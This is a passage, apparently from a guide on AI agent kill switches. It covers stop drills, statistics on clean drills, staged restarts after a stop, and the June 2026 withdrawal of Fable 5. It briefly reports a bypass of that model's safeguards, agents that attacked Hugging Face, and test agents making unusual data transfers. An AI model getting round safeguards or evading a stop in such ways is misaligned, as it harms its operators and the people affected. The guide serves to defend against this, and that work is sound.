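Air Canada fell short at this stage. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still didn't pay the refund, and a year later the tribunal ordered it to pay.

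## Testing the stop and restarting safely

Most of the stopping times given so far for the office-supplies firm and the online shop are assumptions. To measure the real times, a firm has to stop an agent on purpose and record how long it takes. It then has to start the agent again, and a careless restart can repeat orders that suppliers have already accepted.

### A drill for the office-supplies agent

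The drill needs effects that travel the whole live path but do no harm when they arrive. Supplier B might set up a test account that accepts orders and never ships anything, and emails could go to a mailbox outside the firm. The team then takes these steps:

1. Start a test agent and its cartridge sub-agent, and have each place one numbered order a second. The test agent also sends numbered emails.
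2. Put a large order in the queue, leave a failed request waiting to retry, and schedule another run for the next morning.
3. At the same time, run the token and connection tests described earlier, with the copies of the tokens on a separate machine.
4. Have a responder press the switch partway through the work.
5. Keep recording until the slowest queue has run, the last retry is over, the longest token has expired and the next morning's start time has passed.

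Tsipursky describes a similar drill for broadband companies in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless changes, a pending message to a vendor and a queued account update, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks the queue, credentials, delegated tasks and logs, because a green light on a dashboard isn't enough evidence that the agent has stopped.

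The office-supplies firm might get these results:

| What the team records | Where it looks | Time after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Last order or email from the main agent | Supplier B's test account; the outside mailbox | 0.4 seconds |
| Last order from the sub-agent | Supplier B's test account | 3.8 seconds |
| Queued order and retry | Supplier B's test account | Neither arrived |
| Last request over an open connection | The receiving services | 1 second |
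| Last use of the old ordering token | The separate machine | 4 seconds |
| Last use of the old email token | The separate machine | 47 minutes |
| Next morning's run | The runtime's log | Didn't start |

The last effect occurred after 3.8 seconds, but the firm should count this drill as a failure because anyone with a copy of the email token could have kept sending for 47 minutes. The test emails stopped only because the gate blocked them. One working cut can hide another's failure, so the team should also test each of the four cuts with the other three switched off for the test agent.

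Sending requests to an agent can't time a stop more precisely than the gap between the requests. *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that was sending Claude Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute when Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June 2026. The model answered at 6:57:59 p.m. Pacific time, and the next attempt failed at 6:59:00. Willison could therefore tell when his access ended to within about a minute, without any help from Anthropic. Testing a kill switch that works in seconds requires at least one request a second.

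A test agent has its own identity, so stopping it in a drill doesn't show that the switch can find the real agent. The firm should sometimes stop the real agent too. Doing so every month would cost €720 a year, at the €60 per unnecessary stop assumed earlier.

### Teams, lost logins and an absent responder

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which an agent passes if, after the order to stop, it can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. An organisation should give agents no access until they have passed, and it has to test them while they are working as a team.

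A stop needs to halt the agent and remove its access. An agent without access can still ask another agent to act for it, and an idle agent with access can start again. The article describes agents obeying the order, but a switch that works without the agent's cooperation can meet both conditions.

Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed. Suppose the office-supplies agent and two others take their work from a shared task list. The team stops only the office-supplies agent and watches whether another agent picks up its unfinished orders. If an order still gets through, the drill has failed, whichever agent sent it.

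Another drill should block access to the *control plane*, the consoles and accounts through which the firm manages its servers. The team disables the responders' usual logins, so they have to use their separate accounts and the printed runbook. In a second round, the team cuts the connection between the gate and the permission store. No command can then reach the gate, so the lease has to expire by itself. With the settings used earlier, the last effect should occur within 8.5 seconds.

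In the absent-responder drill, the person on duty agrees not to answer. The team records how long it takes to reach a deputy and whether the gate's ten-minute hold ends in a kill when nobody responds. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks firms whether anyone would get a page within the hour on a Saturday. It also asks how long they would need to rotate every credential and when they last did it for real.

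In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test of agents with internet access. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. That can be a respectable time for an unexpected incident, but the office-supplies firm's target is five minutes.

### What a run of clean drills proves

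If the switch fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
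| 299 | 1% |

A switch that fails one time in seven would pass 20 drills in a row about 5% of the time. If a team runs 60 drills without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the switch's failure rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 drills fails, that limit rises to almost 8%. The team should restart the count after a repair, because the earlier drills tested a different version of the switch.

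The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Sixty drills at different hours, with different agents and services, are better evidence than sixty presses in one afternoon, which mostly test the same configuration under the same load. Even varied drills differ from a real emergency, because the responders usually know that a drill is coming and the test agent isn't trying to avoid the stop. Unless the team also introduces a fault without warning, the drills measure only how fast the switch works, not how long people take to notice the problem.

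A drill should count as a success only if the stop met its target time. Suppose the target is ten seconds, and 20 drills have a median of four seconds but the slowest takes 31. At least one drill failed, and the median alone doesn't show it. The report should give the median, the slowest time and the number of drills that never finished. Leaving out the unfinished ones would make the switch look faster than it is.

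Even the slowest time from 20 drills is not a reliable maximum. If nothing changes, the next drill has a one in 21 chance of being slower. The firm needs 59 drills before it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops will be no slower than the slowest drill.

### How often to test

Other fields test emergency equipment at very different intervals. British guidance recommends testing an office fire alarm every week, from a different call point each time. ISO 14119, the standard for devices that stop a machine when somebody opens a guard, requires manual tests for faults that would otherwise go undetected, at least monthly at the highest safety level and yearly at the next. The chief executives of US brokers certify their firms' trading controls once a year.

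A fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between tests, which is six months with yearly tests and 12 hours with nightly ones. Yearly tests are too infrequent for agents, whose tools, models and permissions can change every week. A reasonable schedule would be an automated drill with a test agent every night, a stop of the real agent every month, and a full drill with people and suppliers every quarter. The nightly drill can use a different service each time, just as fire alarm tests rotate through the call points.

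The firm should also repeat the drill after any change to the gate, the harness, the network rules or the way a service checks tokens. If a drill fails, Tsipursky recommends repairing the fault before giving the agent wider permissions.

### Before anyone restarts the agent

None of the forty AI laws, standards and policies that Perez examined fully sets out what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. One of the Chinese regulations does, however, require providers to store the records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat.

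The firm should first save the gate's log, the stop record, any memory copy, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the harness. It should keep them in storage that neither the agent nor its owner can change. According to Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an opinion article on controls for businesses, an agent should never control the only authoritative record of what it did.

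The team then lists every effect that was in flight, starting from the first harmful action and not from the moment of the stop. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* advises checking whether a payment is pending, completed or still stoppable. For an order, that means comparing the gate's record with the supplier's:

| Gate's record | Supplier's record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Order received | Record it, and cancel it if the firm doesn't want it |
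| Released | No order | Treat it as unknown until the supplier confirms that it won't process it |
| Refused or on hold | No order | Submit it again later, if the firm still needs the goods |
| Refused or no entry | Order received | Keep the agent stopped, because there is a path around the gate |

Someone other than the agent's owner should compare the records. Observer reports that Nick Leeson ran Barings bank's trading in Singapore and controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. He hid losses of about £827 million, which brought the bank down in 1995. An internal audit had identified his dual role as a weakness the year before.

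### How a restart can order the same paper twice

Harnesses often save their state so that a job can continue after a crash. If the last save came just before an order for 40 boxes of paper went out, the restored state shows that the office needs 40 boxes but has no record of the order, so the harness orders 40 more.

The duplicate check in *Stop Means Stop* may not prevent a restarted agent from repeating an order, because the check covers only one run. The restarted agent needs a new run ID, so the gate would treat the repeated order as a first one. The team could copy the list of released effects into the new run, but it is simpler to discard the saved state and begin a new job from the suppliers' order books. Unfreezing the old process is riskier still, because it may immediately send a request that the model wrote before the stop.

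### Reopening in stages

At the office-supplies firm, the cause was a stock feed that showed zero for every item. The repair should include a check that rejects such a feed. The team should give the repaired test agent the same bad data to see whether it still places orders, then repeat the stop drill on the repaired version.

The agent should restart with a new identity and new credentials. If the team clears the stop record and reuses the old identity, a forgotten sub-agent or leftover thread might also start working again.

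At first the agent should have much less authority than before:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare orders for a person to submit | After 20 correct orders |
| 2 | Submit orders up to €50, and no more than €200 a day | After 40 more |
| 3 | Work within its normal limits | |

The limits matter because a short run of correct orders proves little, as does a short run of successful drills. After 20 correct orders, up to 14% of the next ones could still be wrong. With 40 orders of at most €50 each, that means up to six wrong orders, costing no more than €300 in total. Observer also recommends widening permissions only for independently tested tasks, and in proportion to the damage a failure could do.

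The first orders after a long stop will be unusually large or frequent because supplies have run down. They may set off the spending and call-rate triggers, so a person should place the overdue orders before the agent restarts.

The firm's two-person rule applies to the restart, and the second approver should see the supplier comparison and the results of the latest drill. The same rule should apply to each increase in the limits. Otherwise one person could restore the agent's full authority hours after two people approved a limited first stage.

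### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, many businesses experienced a stop they hadn't ordered. The US government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.

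Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic stopped access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. Willison's access ended at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

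The scope of a stop therefore depends on which agents the operator can tell apart at the time. For example, a firm that wants to stop only the agents that handled one customer's data needs a record of which ones did. Without that record, the firm has to stop them all.

Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Until 7 July, subscribers on most plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance, though that limit may have had more to do with capacity than safety.

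Before the return, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the safeguards. Perez says current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return, which requires evidence first. However, the evidence was disputed, and Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

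### When someone else can withdraw the model

Customers got hardly any notice of the stop. Willison had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 p.m., which left him about an hour before the model disappeared. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026) points out that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access within hours and had no backup plan. No one knew how long the stop would last. On the fifteenth day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported only that insiders expected the limits to end as soon as the following week.

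A firm whose agent depends on such a model should treat the model's withdrawal as an unplanned stop. The agent may lose the model after placing an order but before recording it, so the firm has to compare records with its suppliers, as it would after using its own switch. It should also close the gate, because retries and queued orders can still go out without the model.

The harness should not switch to another model by itself. The error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and a developer could easily program a harness to follow such advice. A model the firm had never tested would then be spending its money. The firm should test the replacement in advance, including a stop drill, and start it with low limits.

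The right replacement also depends on which kinds of withdrawal a firm wants to prepare for. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so one of them could have served as the replacement. An order against the whole company would have required another provider. The SANS Institute asks whether a firm could switch to capacity it controls, such as a model on its own servers, without a new purchasing process. Smaller companies may find this hard. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says they are more likely to depend on the same few leading models and have less money to spread across several.

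For some work, people are the best fallback. The office-supplies firm would have missed 12 working mornings, but an employee could have ordered the paper. The online shop's 30 staff could not have answered every customer for 19 days, so the shop has a much stronger reason to keep a second model tested and ready. Either firm can check its plan by blocking its own access to the model for a morning.

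A model can also behave differently when it returns. McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests instead. A coding agent that ran entirely on Fable 5 before 12 June might therefore use two models in a single task in July. Its owner should repeat the tests and restore the agent in stages, even though the firm changed nothing.
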